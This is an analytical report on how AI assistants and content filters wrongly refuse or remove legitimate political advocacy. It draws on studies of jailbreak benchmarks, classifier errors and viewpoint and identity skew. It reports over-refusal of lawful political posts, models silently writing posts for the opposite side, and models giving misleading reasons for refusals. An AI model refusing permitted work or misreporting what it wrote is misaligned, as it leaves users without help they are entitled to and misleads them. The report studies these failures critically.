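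In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this problem in 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had written to test jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of large AI companies. They reported that jailbreaks in the "political activities" category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban.

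Chouldechova and colleagues checked those ten requests against the policy that was probably in force at the time. It prohibited campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". They concluded that helping with one request, for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, would clearly break the policy. They judged seven others borderline and two clearly not violations.

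One borderline request was for "persuasive scripts for calling my constituents during my political campaign". Llama 3 responded with basic templates. In one, the candidate gives a name, an office and a district, then asks what is on the voter's mind. Chouldechova and colleagues thought it a stretch to call this persuasive, and the policy arguably covered only scripts tailored to a particular group. Another borderline request was for talking points in favour of an unspecified policy, and Llama 3 chose single-payer healthcare. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that somebody might want to give such a speech without taking part in a formal campaign or lobbying effort.

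Some of these verdicts depend on wording, because most of the requests begin with "Can you" or "Could you" and a model can truthfully answer yes without producing anything. One of the two clear non-violations was a request for a high volume of social media posts promoting a campaign, and it was judged one largely because Llama 3 replied by asking for more details. The count therefore shows that the requests are a bad test of OpenAI's policy, but it doesn't show how many of them describe harmless work. The requests for a phone script or talking points don't ask for manipulation in the sense used here.

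Better-written requests would fix only part of the problem, because even a benchmark that tested OpenAI's policy perfectly would count a truthful campaign email as harmful.

The claim that benchmarks like this make assistants refuse petitions is only an inference. Training a model to do well on Chu and colleagues' list would probably teach it to refuse help with speeches and phone scripts, but the critique doesn't examine how any model was trained. It also covers only the political requests in one benchmark, and other benchmarks may classify such requests more sensibly. Researchers could test the claim directly by training two copies of a model, marking campaign requests as harmful for only one of them, and then asking both to write the tenants' three texts.

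### Alarming words and what the writer means

Assistants have long refused some harmless requests because of a single word. XSTest, a test set from 2023, became known for questions such as how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a computer program.

Newer models still have trouble separating a word from its use. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge the same texts under three separate rules:

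- The wording rule covered openly offensive language, but told the models to ignore mild, joking or quoted uses.
- The intent rule covered text whose author was promoting harm, and excluded criticism and neutral reporting.
- The instructions rule covered practical details that would help somebody cause harm.

Under the wording rule, all four models had many more false alarms than missed violations in the two datasets with a breakdown of errors. In a collection of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the violations, but only 63% of its verdicts were correct. Under the intent rule, 91% of its verdicts on the same comments were correct, but it caught only a third of the comments with harmful intent. Its accuracy was high mainly because there were few such comments.

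A filter with both weaknesses could block the tenants' furious petition and allow the landlord's calm forgeries. But the pattern varied. In a set of conversations between people and chatbots, three of the models, including GPT-5.2, also had more false alarms than misses when they judged intent. The set includes a question about which piracy websites to avoid. Llama 3.1 judged that the question itself contained practical help with causing harm, apparently because it mentioned piracy.

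The correct answers in this experiment are open to dispute because they came from a formula applied to another model's (GPT-4.1's) scores for each text. Five people checked 200 of the texts, and their majority view matched the formula 82% of the time on wording, 84% on intent and 98% on instructions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ordinary testing misses these failures because many moderation datasets combine several kinds of harm under a single "unsafe" label, so a model can score well without identifying which rule a text breaks. Even a model that can draw a distinction may not act on it, like the Chinese-developed models that refused to write criticism even though they could distinguish it from a call to action.

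Political speech against sexism poses the same difficulty, because people who denounce abuse often repeat its words and can sound just as angry as the abusers. In *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, Dutta and Banducci (2025) collected tweets about female members of the UK Parliament in 2022, and annotators labelled 1,343 of them as sexist, anti-sexist or neither. Five small open models given the same task labelled too many tweets as sexist and often misclassified those that opposed sexism.

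The best combination of model and instructions, which used Mistral, reached an average F1 of only 0.54 across the three categories. Extra guidance didn't reliably help, and Mistral did worse when given examples. The models overestimated the amount of both sexist and anti-sexist speech most in April, after a newspaper alleged that Angela Rayner, a Labour MP, had tried to distract Boris Johnson in Parliament by crossing and uncrossing her legs. The models' measured uncertainty barely differed between categories, so a platform couldn't use it to pick out doubtful tweets for a person to check.

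The scoring may exaggerate part of this failure. Three annotators labelled each of 510 tweets, and the researchers used whichever label got the fewest votes, to preserve minority readings. If one annotator saw a tweet as anti-sexist and two saw it as neither, it counted as anti-sexist, and a model that agreed with the majority was marked wrong. But the same method put more tweets in the sexist category, and the models still overestimated how many belonged there.

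Dutta and Banducci studied sexism and Zhang and colleagues studied harmful content, so applying their results to manipulation is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Suppose the tenants find out about the forged letters and post a warning: "Don't fall for the fake tenants! Paid agents are flooding the council with lies." The warning is angry, contains an instruction, and uses many words that also appear in discussions of astroturfing. A classifier that relies on vocabulary might flag the warning but not the forged letters. If forty neighbours shared the warning within an hour, a platform that looks for accounts behaving alike would have another reason to suspect them.

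### Why most alarms can be false

The arithmetic that undermines bot detectors applies to manipulation filters too. Suppose that an assistant or platform handles 1,000,000 messages and 1% of them are manipulative. The filter catches 90% of the manipulative messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. (All these numbers are invented for illustration.)

The filter catches 9,000 of the 10,000 manipulative messages. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 legitimate messages, which is 49,500. Of the 58,500 messages it flags in total, more than five in six are therefore false alarms, which is a precision of about 15%.

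The result depends heavily on the false positive rate and on how common manipulation is. The filter still catches 90% of the manipulation in each row below.

| Share of messages that are manipulative | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 10% | 5% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
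| 0.1% | 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 2% |

Even if the filter in the first row caught every manipulative message, its precision would rise only from 15% to 17%, because the 49,500 false flags would remain.

Test results can hide this problem because researchers usually test detectors on collections with far more manipulation than real traffic is likely to contain. About 57% of the articles that Jose and colleagues assembled for their detector were propaganda. If their test articles had the same mix, a precision of 98% implies that the detector wrongly flagged about 2.7% of the ordinary ones. With the same error rates and only 1% propaganda, its precision would drop to about 27%. Srivastav and colleagues similarly conclude that auditors checking AI systems for hidden agendas will either be overwhelmed by false alarms or miss the rare real cases unless the false positive rate is extremely small.

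Like Meta's figure for all posts, an overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for advocacy. Suppose that 20,000 of the 990,000 legitimate messages are civic advocacy. At an overall rate of 0.5%, the filter wrongly flags 4,950 legitimate messages. If half of those are advocacy, it wrongly flags 2,475 of the 20,000 advocacy messages, or about one in eight, while the company could truthfully report an overall rate of one in 200.

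### When a false alarm is the cheaper mistake

Some wrongful blocks happen because the company has decided to accept them in order to catch more manipulation. A classifier usually produces a probability, and somebody has to choose how high it must be before the filter acts. The standard way to choose is to compare the expected harm from blocking legitimate speech with the expected harm from letting manipulation through.

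Let p be the probability that a message breaks the rules, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the filter flags the message, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it lets the message through, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the filter should flag the message when

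p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If blocking a genuine letter is as bad as missing a forged one, the threshold for blocking is a 50% chance of forgery. If missing a forgery is nine times as bad as blocking a genuine letter, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The filter would then block a letter with an 11% chance of being forged. Among a hundred such letters, it would stop about 89 genuine ones to catch 11 forgeries.

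Whether a filter seems worth using depends on how much harm we assign to a miss compared with a false alarm. If each false alarm from the filter with 15% precision counts as one unit of harm and each miss counts as nine, having no filter causes 90,000 units, because all 10,000 manipulative messages get through. The filter reduces the total to 58,500, with 49,500 from false alarms and 9,000 from the 1,000 messages it misses, so it is worth using even though most of its flags are wrong. If a miss counts as only one unit, having no filter causes 10,000 units and using the filter causes 50,500, so the company would do better to switch it off.

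A company has some reason to weigh misses heavily, because a fake campaign that reaches the newspapers embarrasses it, while a tenant who gets a refusal may just give up. This is a guess about incentives, and the nine-to-one ratio is invented, but companies do change their thresholds, as Meta did in October 2023.

The rule also assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate, but they can be far too high when manipulation is rare. Suppose half of a classifier's training examples are manipulative, and it has learned to give accurate probabilities for that mixture. A score of 90% then means odds of nine to one that a message is manipulative. If real messages resemble the training examples except that only 1% are manipulative, the correct odds are 99 times lower, or one to eleven. That is a probability of about 8%, below even the 10% threshold. A company that applied the 10% threshold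 to the uncorrected scores would block letters that had only about a one in 900 chance of being forged.

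## Do the errors fall more heavily on some viewpoints or groups?

Conservatives complain that technology companies silence them, and so do transgender, Black and pro-Palestinian users. The best evidence of unequal treatment concerns identity. Commercial hate speech classifiers tend to give a harmless sentence a higher risk score if it mentions gay people. The evidence on left-wing and right-wing views is more limited, although three older AI models were less likely to write in a right-wing voice than a left-wing one. None of the studies below tested a filter built to detect manipulation, so they show only how related filters behave.

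### What would show viewpoint skew

In 2023, critics accused OpenAI of bias because ChatGPT had reportedly written a poem praising Joe Biden but refused to write one praising Donald Trump. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University mention the claim in their chapter of *That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025), a report for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. The two requests are paired prompts, identical except for the politician's name, but a single pair can't show whether the refusal came from politics, chance or some other difference between the two men.

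A convincing test needs many pairs of opposing requests on many topics, with several tries at each request. The requests in each pair must match in everything except their position. The tenants' petition, for example, could be paired with one from a landlords' association against compulsory mould inspections, equally angry and accurate and signed in the association's own name. The test would show viewpoint skew if an assistant regularly wrote one side's petitions and refused the other's, or if a classifier regularly gave one side higher risk scores.

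Counting removals is much easier than building matched pairs, but the totals can mislead. Suppose that supporters of an Orange party and a Purple party each publish 1,000 posts. A filter catches 90% of the posts that break the rules and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, whichever party they support. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Orange | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 40 | 10 |
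| Correct removals | 36 | 9 |
| Wrongful removals | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| All removals | 45.6 | 18.9 |
| Share of removals that are wrongful | 21% | 52% |

The false positive rate is the same for both parties, yet Orange supporters can correctly complain that they lose more than twice as many posts, and Purple supporters that most of their removals are mistakes.

Equal totals wouldn't prove that the filter was fair, either. If it removed 45.6 Purple posts and only 9 of them broke the rules, it would wrongly flag 36.6 of the 990 legitimate ones. That is a false positive rate of 3.7%, nearly four times the rate for Orange.

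### Suspensions after the 2020 election

Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues sampled 9,000 Twitter users from October 2020 for a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Half had shared the hashtag #Trump2020 and half had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024).

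Before the election, the median user in the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites as the median user in the Biden group. A company that enforced a politically neutral rule against misinformation would therefore probably have suspended more Trump supporters.

The Trump group shared far more links to low-quality sites whether the quality ratings came from eight professional fact-checkers, a politically balanced panel of 970 Republicans and Democrats, or the panel's Republicans alone. Mosleh's team included the panel ratings because they anticipated the objection that a liberal lean among the fact-checkers could alone explain the gap. Tech Policy Press' *Scientists respond to FTC inquiry into tech censorship* quotes the Washington Post making that objection.

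In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used Community Notes instead of fact-checkers. Community Notes is a programme on X in which a post counts as misleading only if a diverse group of users agree that it is. Users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, and the researchers found no surplus of Republicans on X large enough to explain the difference.

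A more serious weakness is that outsiders don't know why Twitter suspended those accounts, as Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* points out. An untrustworthy site can publish a true story, and someone who shares many links from such sites may lose their account for an unrelated reason, such as harassment. Mosleh's team acknowledge that their analysis doesn't rule out bias. It shows only that the unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias by themselves.

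The pattern may also depend on timing. The researchers found similar associations in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, but the suspensions followed an election that Trump falsely claimed to have won. Reason suggests that after the 2016 election, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to share dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat.

Which side breaks the rules more often may also depend on the rule. In *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025) analysed how more than 13 million Twitter users shared messages by members of the US Congress between 2009 and 2019. Liberals shared messages that a standard classifier rated as more toxic. A filter for hostile language might therefore flag more liberals while a filter for misinformation flagged more conservatives, even if neither filter was biased. Alternatively,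 the toxicity classifier might have mistaken denunciations of abuse for abuse, like the models that overcounted sexist tweets.

A better design compares content that is equally likely to break the rules. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, by Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, describes two studies of YouTube by a team led by Jiang. The team found that comments under right-leaning videos were moderated more heavily, but linked this to higher levels of misinformation, hate speech and extreme partisanship. In the follow-up study, comments under left- and right-leaning videos were equally likely to be moderated. Such a comparison works only if the measure of hate speech is itself fair to both sides.

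### AI assistants and the left–right divide

Researchers who test AI assistants can avoid the problem of unequal behaviour because they write the requests themselves. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024) gave 13 models 2,200 prompts for an imaginary disinformation campaign in the UK. Many of the prompts differed only in the political identity of the supposed speaker. One template asked for a tweet in which either a left-wing or a right-wing citizen complained that an MP had misused campaign funds.

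Most of the models rarely refused. The three that refused most often, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were all much more likely to refuse the right-wing version. They were also more likely to refuse to write about Labour MPs than about Conservative ones, and about women than about men. Both political differences worked against the right, since these models were less willing to speak as a right-wing citizen or to help someone attack a Labour politician.

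This is evidence of viewpoint skew, but most of it concerns requests that a model ought to refuse. A model that blocks right-wing disinformation but allows left-wing disinformation is unfair, though it may not block any honest right-wing campaigners. However, Williams and colleagues note that much of the material could look harmless, and one template asked only for the Twitter biography of a left-wing or right-wing resident of a named town. A model that refuses that request because it contains the words "right-wing" might also refuse a genuine request from a conservative group.

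Williams and colleagues also put 50 good-faith questions about elections to each model. They write in their summary that models that refused malicious prompts also refused benign ones, but their detailed results are more mixed. Llama 2 and Gemma refused some of the benign questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused none, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral each refused one, although they had refused no malicious prompts. These were requests for information, not for help with advocacy, so the results aren't evidence of how any of these models would have treated a petition. All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier.

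In August and September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tested eight newer models on 64 lawful but controversial prompts. They requested the arguments people make for a position in 24 prompts and a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. The topics included reparations for slavery, transgender athletes, and whether Russia or Ukraine was responsible for the war. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it did the task and added counterarguments. The think tank had run a smaller version of the test on three companies' models in February 2024.

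| Share of prompts accepted | Arguments, 2025 | Facebook posts, 2025 | Facebook posts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 0% |
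| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | not tested |

All the American and French models would explain a controversial position, but most were less willing to promote it. Anthropic's written rules may account for some of Claude's refusals, because the test ended on 10 September 2025, five days before the company lifted its ban on advocacy for a political position.

These measurements of over-refusal don't show whether the refusals favoured one side. GPT-5 refused about a third of the Facebook posts, but the total would be the same whether it refused both sides of some issues or the same political side of many. In the 2024 test, chatbots were unwilling to write a post against transgender women competing in women's sport, but that shows skew only if they would have written the opposite post. All the refusals to provide arguments, however, came from the two Chinese companies' models and concerned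 topics that are sensitive in China, such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre.

### Posts that argue for the wrong side

Greene and Shapiro used a more systematic method in their chapter. They took 50 headlines from June 2025, published by American and international outlets as different as the Guardian, Daily Kos, Breitbart and Infowars, and used AI models to turn them into 264 opinion questions. They then asked GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 to answer each question both yes and no, and to write a social media post for each answer.

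No model refused a single request. But some of them wrote posts for the opposite side without telling the user.

| Posts that argued for the wrong side | User asked for "yes" | User asked for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | 2% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 3% |

A reversed post is about as useless to the user as a refusal, and could be worse if an automated campaign tool published it before anyone read it.

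Requests to argue "no" went wrong more often. This may be because the researchers told the models to write questions that took the headline for granted, so a "no" post often had to dispute the premise. "Yes" and "no" don't correspond to left and right, but several of the reversed posts did involve positions associated with the American right. GPT-4o and DeepSeek both tended to defend public broadcasting when asked to argue against funding it. GPT-4o also defended Elon Musk's freedom to support any party when asked to argue that he should face consequences for funding Democrats.

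These examples suggest a skew against the right but don't establish one, because Greene and Shapiro sorted the questions by topic, not political side, and some topics had only five questions. GPT-4o labeled which side each post took and agreed with human coders 89% of the time, so differences of a few points mean little.

Some of the opposing posts were also unfairly matched. All four models reversed some requested posts on LGBT topics, including ones saying that people should be ashamed of being bisexual. The opposite post insults nobody, so a model that writes only the opposite might be following a rule against demeaning people rather than favouring a party. Someone who thinks such rules are political would still call this bias, but testing models with a matched pair of petitions about mould inspections would avoid the dispute.

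According to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Meta reported that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% for Llama 3.3 to below 2% for Llama 4. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4 was less likely than its predecessor to outright refuse ambiguous requests on sensitive subjects. Lower refusal rates limit how many requests a bias can affect, but even at 2%, all the refusals could be of requests from one side.

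How a test scores refusals can decide its result. Suppose a model refuses to write half of the landlords' petitions and none of the tenants'. If the test compares only the quality of the petitions the model writes, it may rate the model as even-handed. A model that refuses every petition from both sides would have no skew but would be useless to both. Reporting the refusal rate for each side would expose both problems.

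The paired prompts that Liu and colleagues wrote in 2026 meet that standard for one kind of viewpoint, support for or opposition to a government policy. The four US-developed models refused neither side when the requests were set in democracies. That is reassuring, but supporters and opponents of a policy can both come from either end of the political spectrum, so the comparison doesn't test for left-right bias.

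### Hate speech classifiers and identity

The clearest results come from audits of classifiers. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 with about five million queries. They used four collections of text that people had already labelled as hateful or harmless. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written statements with implied hate, and SBIC has real posts that imply stereotypes. Civil Comments contains longer online comments, and HateXplain has short, explicit posts. The services wrongly flagged these shares of the harmless texts:

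| False positive rate | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 12.9% | 7.5% | 44.2% |
| Google | 39.1% | 50.3% | 58.4% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 32.0% | 20.4% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 9.0% | 17.1% | 41.1% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw) | 1.2% | 21.8% | 3.3% | 42.3% |

Filters would probably make fewer errors on ordinary messages, since these collections are full of difficult cases. A filter that rarely flags harmless messages may also miss many hateful ones. Perspective wrongly flagged hardly any of the harmless ToxiGen statements, but it missed about three-quarters of the hateful ones.

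The errors fell unevenly. In one set of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

A difference like that could arise because the harmless statements about one group are harder to classify. To test for this, Hartmann and colleagues took tens of thousands of sentences and changed only the word for a group, for example by replacing a term for a majority with one for a minority. Most minority terms raised the score. Terms for LGBTQ people raised it in every service, and the word "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a platform removes anything that scores above 0.5, an increase of that size would cause it to remove a harmless sentence that had scored 0.3.

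The effect didn't apply to every minority. Terms for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

This matters for advocacy because campaigners can hardly avoid naming the people they campaign for. When Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 928 wrongly flagged texts by hand, 6% to 9% of each service's errors involved counter-speech, or speech that challenges hatred. For most services, a larger share came from neutral sentences that merely mentioned a group. If the tenants' petition said the landlord was leaving Muslim families in the dampest flats, the word "Muslim" might raise the petition's score even though the sentence objects to discrimination.

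Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, audited five services, some of them designed to filter what AI models write. They calculated the false positive rate for text about each of nine groups and divided it by the overall rate, so a result of 2 means that a filter wrongly flags text about that group twice as often as usual. (For services that return only a score, they compared median scores instead.)

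Their results suggest that such filters don't harm only minorities. In collections of online comments and similar short texts, OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged text about non-Christian religions at 2.2 times its overall rate of about 20%. But Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and Claude with a moderation prompt from Anthropic had their worst ratios for text about white people, at 2.3 and 2.0. In a second set of texts, which combined film and television summaries with OpenAI's own moderation dataset, Claude wrongly flagged about a quarter of the acceptable text about men, compared with 8% overall. Text about Christians and heterosexual people generally fared better.

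The team also read 50 wrongly flagged or high-scoring texts per service from the online comments and noted what they were about. Politics came up in 42 of the 50 for OpenAI, 35 for Claude, 26 for Llama Guard and 25 for Google, but only 6 for Perspective. The collections contain a lot of online arguments, so much of the text that the filters correctly approved may also have been political, and these counts don't establish that most of the filters are particularly bad at judging political speech. Google's service also labels topics such as politics and religion, so some of its high scores may have been correct labels.

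Neither audit compared left-wing with right-wing text. A filter that reacts to the word "gay" could flag both a call for gay marriage and a sermon against it, and whether that hurts one side more depends on who uses the word and how. The services were looking for hate, violence and similar harms, so none of these errors involved mistaking text for manipulation.

### What users say they lost

Platforms rarely let outsiders see what they remove, so for a 2021 paper, Haimson and colleagues asked 909 Americans whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Forty-six percent of transgender participants said they had lost content, compared with 26% of cisgender participants. The figure was 34% for conservatives, 30% for liberals and 25% for moderates. Black participants didn't report significantly more content removals than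 white participants, but 16% of them said they had lost an account, compared with 10% of white participants.

In a second survey, the researchers asked people what had happened and analysed 207 answers from the three groups that had reported more removals than others.

| Type of content removed | Conservative (70 people) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 24% | 23% | 21% |
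| Clearly false, in the researchers' view | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| About Covid-19 | 19% | 6% | 2% |
| Taken down as "adult" despite following the rules | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 1% | 15% | 7% |
| About racial justice or racism | 1% | 6% | 11% |

Haimson and colleagues found that conservative, transgender and Black users were about equally likely to describe losing political content. The researchers concluded that platforms mostly removed harmful material from conservatives, but often removed legitimate or borderline posts about identity and racism from transgender and Black users. Some people belonged to more than one group, and one answer could fit several categories.

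The conservative complaint looks fairly weak in these figures. Conservatives were only four percentage points more likely than liberals to have lost content, and many described posts that plainly broke the rules, including pornography and a declaration of hatred for LGBT people. But the researchers, who describe themselves as politically liberal, decided which posts were false. Their examples of misinformation include a post saying that 2% of children would catch Covid when schools reopened, which was a prediction that could have turned out right. A conservative team might have classed some of these posts as doubtful.

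The complaints of transgender and Black users deserve the same scrutiny. The users reported all the removals themselves, and people tend to describe their own posts favorably. The researchers also treated criticism of dominant groups as a grey area because they believe power matters when judging an insult. One participant posted "Men are trash" about being sexually assaulted. If a moderator removed that post under a rule that protects men and women equally, they may have applied the rule correctly, and the dispute is then about whether the rule is good.

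The Orange and Purple parties also illustrate why the makeup of removals can mislead. Even if platforms wrongly removed the same share of every group's legitimate posts, mistakes would make up a larger part of the removals in a group that seldom broke the rules. So the contrast between mostly correct and mostly mistaken removals doesn't prove that the false positive rates differ. The finding that 46% of transgender participants had lost content is stronger evidence, because if a group has more posts removed than others but doesn't break the rules more often, more of its removals must be mistakes. The survey can't confirm that transgender participants followed the rules as often as everyone else, but the removals of surgery information and a coming-out post suggest they did.

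Several Black participants had lost posts that described racism. One said Facebook had removed a discussion of anti-racism as hateful because it mentioned white people negatively. It is hard to describe racism without saying who did what to whom, so a filter that reacts to hostile statements about a race is likely to catch some of these accounts. This might also help explain why Llama Guard and Claude so often wrongly flagged text about white people, though Proebsting and colleagues didn't test that explanation. If so, the same kind of false positive could look like bias in favour of white people in one study and bias against them in another.

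Very few of the 207 participants described being flagged for anything like manipulation. Eight mentioned an account that was spam, or that a platform said was spam, and four mentioned impersonation. Six of the eight were Black and two were conservative, but there are too few cases to tell whether filters for deceptive accounts treat one group worse than another.

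## What do these errors cost free expression?

A wrongful block does the most harm when a platform removes a call to protest a few days before the event, because the organisers lose their audience and an appeal may take too long. A refusal by an AI assistant usually does less harm, since people can write the text themselves or try another tool, though this is much easier for some than for others. Most of the measurements below come from platforms, and the most detailed one concerns posts removed as toxic, an error related to wrongly flagging posts as manipulation.

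### The human rights test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty between states, protects the freedom to seek, receive and share ideas of all kinds. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), which interprets the article, includes canvassing, pamphlets, posters and banners. A government that wants to restrict this freedom has to meet four requirements:

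- Legality: the restriction is in a law that people can look up, and it is precise enough for them to know how to comply. It can't leave officials to decide as they please.
- Legitimate aim: the restriction protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. No other aim counts.
- Necessity: the government could not protect the same interest without restricting speech.
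- Proportionality: the restriction actually works, is the least intrusive one that would, and does not cost more than the interest is worth.

If a government copied OpenAI's ban on lobbying into law without defining "lobbying", the law would probably fail the legality test, because the tenants' organiser couldn't tell whether a template letter broke it. A ban on forged letters would do much better because it would be easy to understand and would protect other people's rights. In the OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*, adopted in October 2025, four international experts on free expression warn that AI can interfere with people's absolute right to form opinions free from manipulation. Human rights law therefore gives governments reason to act against manipulation as well as to leave petitions alone.

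Limits on volume are more doubtful. The UN Human Rights Committee has expressed concern about Japan's ban on door-to-door canvassing and its limits on how much written material campaigns may distribute. OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messages resembles the limits on written material. The Committee also holds that rules protecting voters from intimidation must not prevent people from calling for a boycott of a vote that isn't compulsory. OpenAI's rule against "demobilization" might forbid such a call.

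A government must also show a direct and immediate connection between the particular message and the threat. Blocking a letter because it has an 11% chance of being forged would be hard to justify under that standard. The Committee also says that insulting a public figure does not by itself justify a penalty, so the councillors would have to tolerate the furious petition.

### What companies owe their users

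Meta and OpenAI are not parties to the treaty, but the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to every company. Under them, a company should avoid infringing people's rights, look for possible harm before it launches or changes a product, consult the people it might affect, and put right any harm it causes. The principles count omissions among a company's activities, so they can apply to an assistant's refusal as well as to a platform's removal. But they are a standard of conduct, and legal liability depends mostly on national law.

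It's also unclear how strictly a company should apply a test written for governments. An app for writing wedding speeches can surely turn down political work. Meta has less of an excuse, because a community may have nowhere else to post a notice that everybody will see. The Guiding Principles allow for this difference to some extent, since what a company is expected to do depends partly on how severe its effects are, judged by their scale, scope and whether they can be undone.

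The U.S. First Amendment restricts the government, so a private company that blocks the tenants' petition doesn't violate it. The amendment may even protect the company. In the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts, the majority reasoned that a state may not force private companies to carry messages in order to improve the balance of opinion. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes the passage in which the Court calls choosing what to include or exclude "expressive activity of its own". The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) explains that the Court didn't finally decide whether either law could stand. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. The case was about social media, and it also didn't settle whether an AI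 assistant's refusal is its developer's own expression.

The same removal could therefore breach the Guiding Principles and enjoy constitutional protection in the United States.

The US Federal Trade Commission has treated AI answers as a consumer protection issue. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, objects that all but one of the Commission's examples are hypothetical, whereas the Oversight Board documented real refusals to criticise repressive governments. The proposal would probably do little for the tenants, since asking for a petition isn't asking a factual question.

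### Time and audience

If the tenants' call to gather comes down on Tuesday and goes back up on Friday, their appeal to the platform has succeeded, but too late for Thursday's council meeting. Similarly, Meta restored the Iranian user's cartoon after the official holiday had passed, and the final decision on the Cuban protest video took fifteen months. These individual cases don't show how often appeals come too late. Ordinary error figures don't either, because a wrongly removed call to protest counts the same as a wrongly removed holiday photo.

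An assistant's refusal usually causes a short delay, unless the company also suspends the account. The organiser learns of the refusal within seconds and still has until Thursday to write the notice.

Reduced reach can cut attendance by more than it cuts views, because people often decide whether to attend by guessing how many others will. Suppose 20 of the 60 households will come if they hear about the gathering, another 20 will come only if they expect at least 20 others, and the remaining 20 will stay home. If everyone sees the post and guesses correctly, 40 households come. If the platform shows the post to only half of each group, 10 households from the first group come and the 10 from the second group who saw it stay away because they expect too few others, so halving the reach cuts attendance by three-quarters.

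The example is invented, and residents of a building with a noticeboard in the hall would cope better than a movement spread across a city. But it suggests why view counts are a poor measure of what organisers lose.

### Misleading reasons and private refusals

A person who knows why a filter blocked a message can correct it, appeal or complain. The models in the Oversight Board's tests often gave reasons that their own behaviour contradicted, such as a rule against criticising any political leader. If an assistant gives the tenants that reason, they may weaken the petition by removing the councillors' names, only to be refused again. They might also conclude that the petition is illegal. The Board points out that models confidently present such explanations as fact, and that users may suspect government influence but be unable to confirm or disprove it.

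Meta followed the Board's recommendation to tell people specifically why it removed their content, including when a government had asked for the removal, and in 2024 it published evidence that the notices were reaching users. The Board has documented assistants giving misleading reasons, but it examined only the models' responses, so its results don't show how many people believe those reasons or what they do next.

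Refusals by assistants are also much harder for others to notice than removed posts. Followers can see that a post has vanished, and researchers can track 800 posts about a referendum and count the ones that disappear. An assistant refuses in a private conversation, so unless the user complains publicly, only the company has a record. A thousand organisers could get the same refusal without learning about each other.

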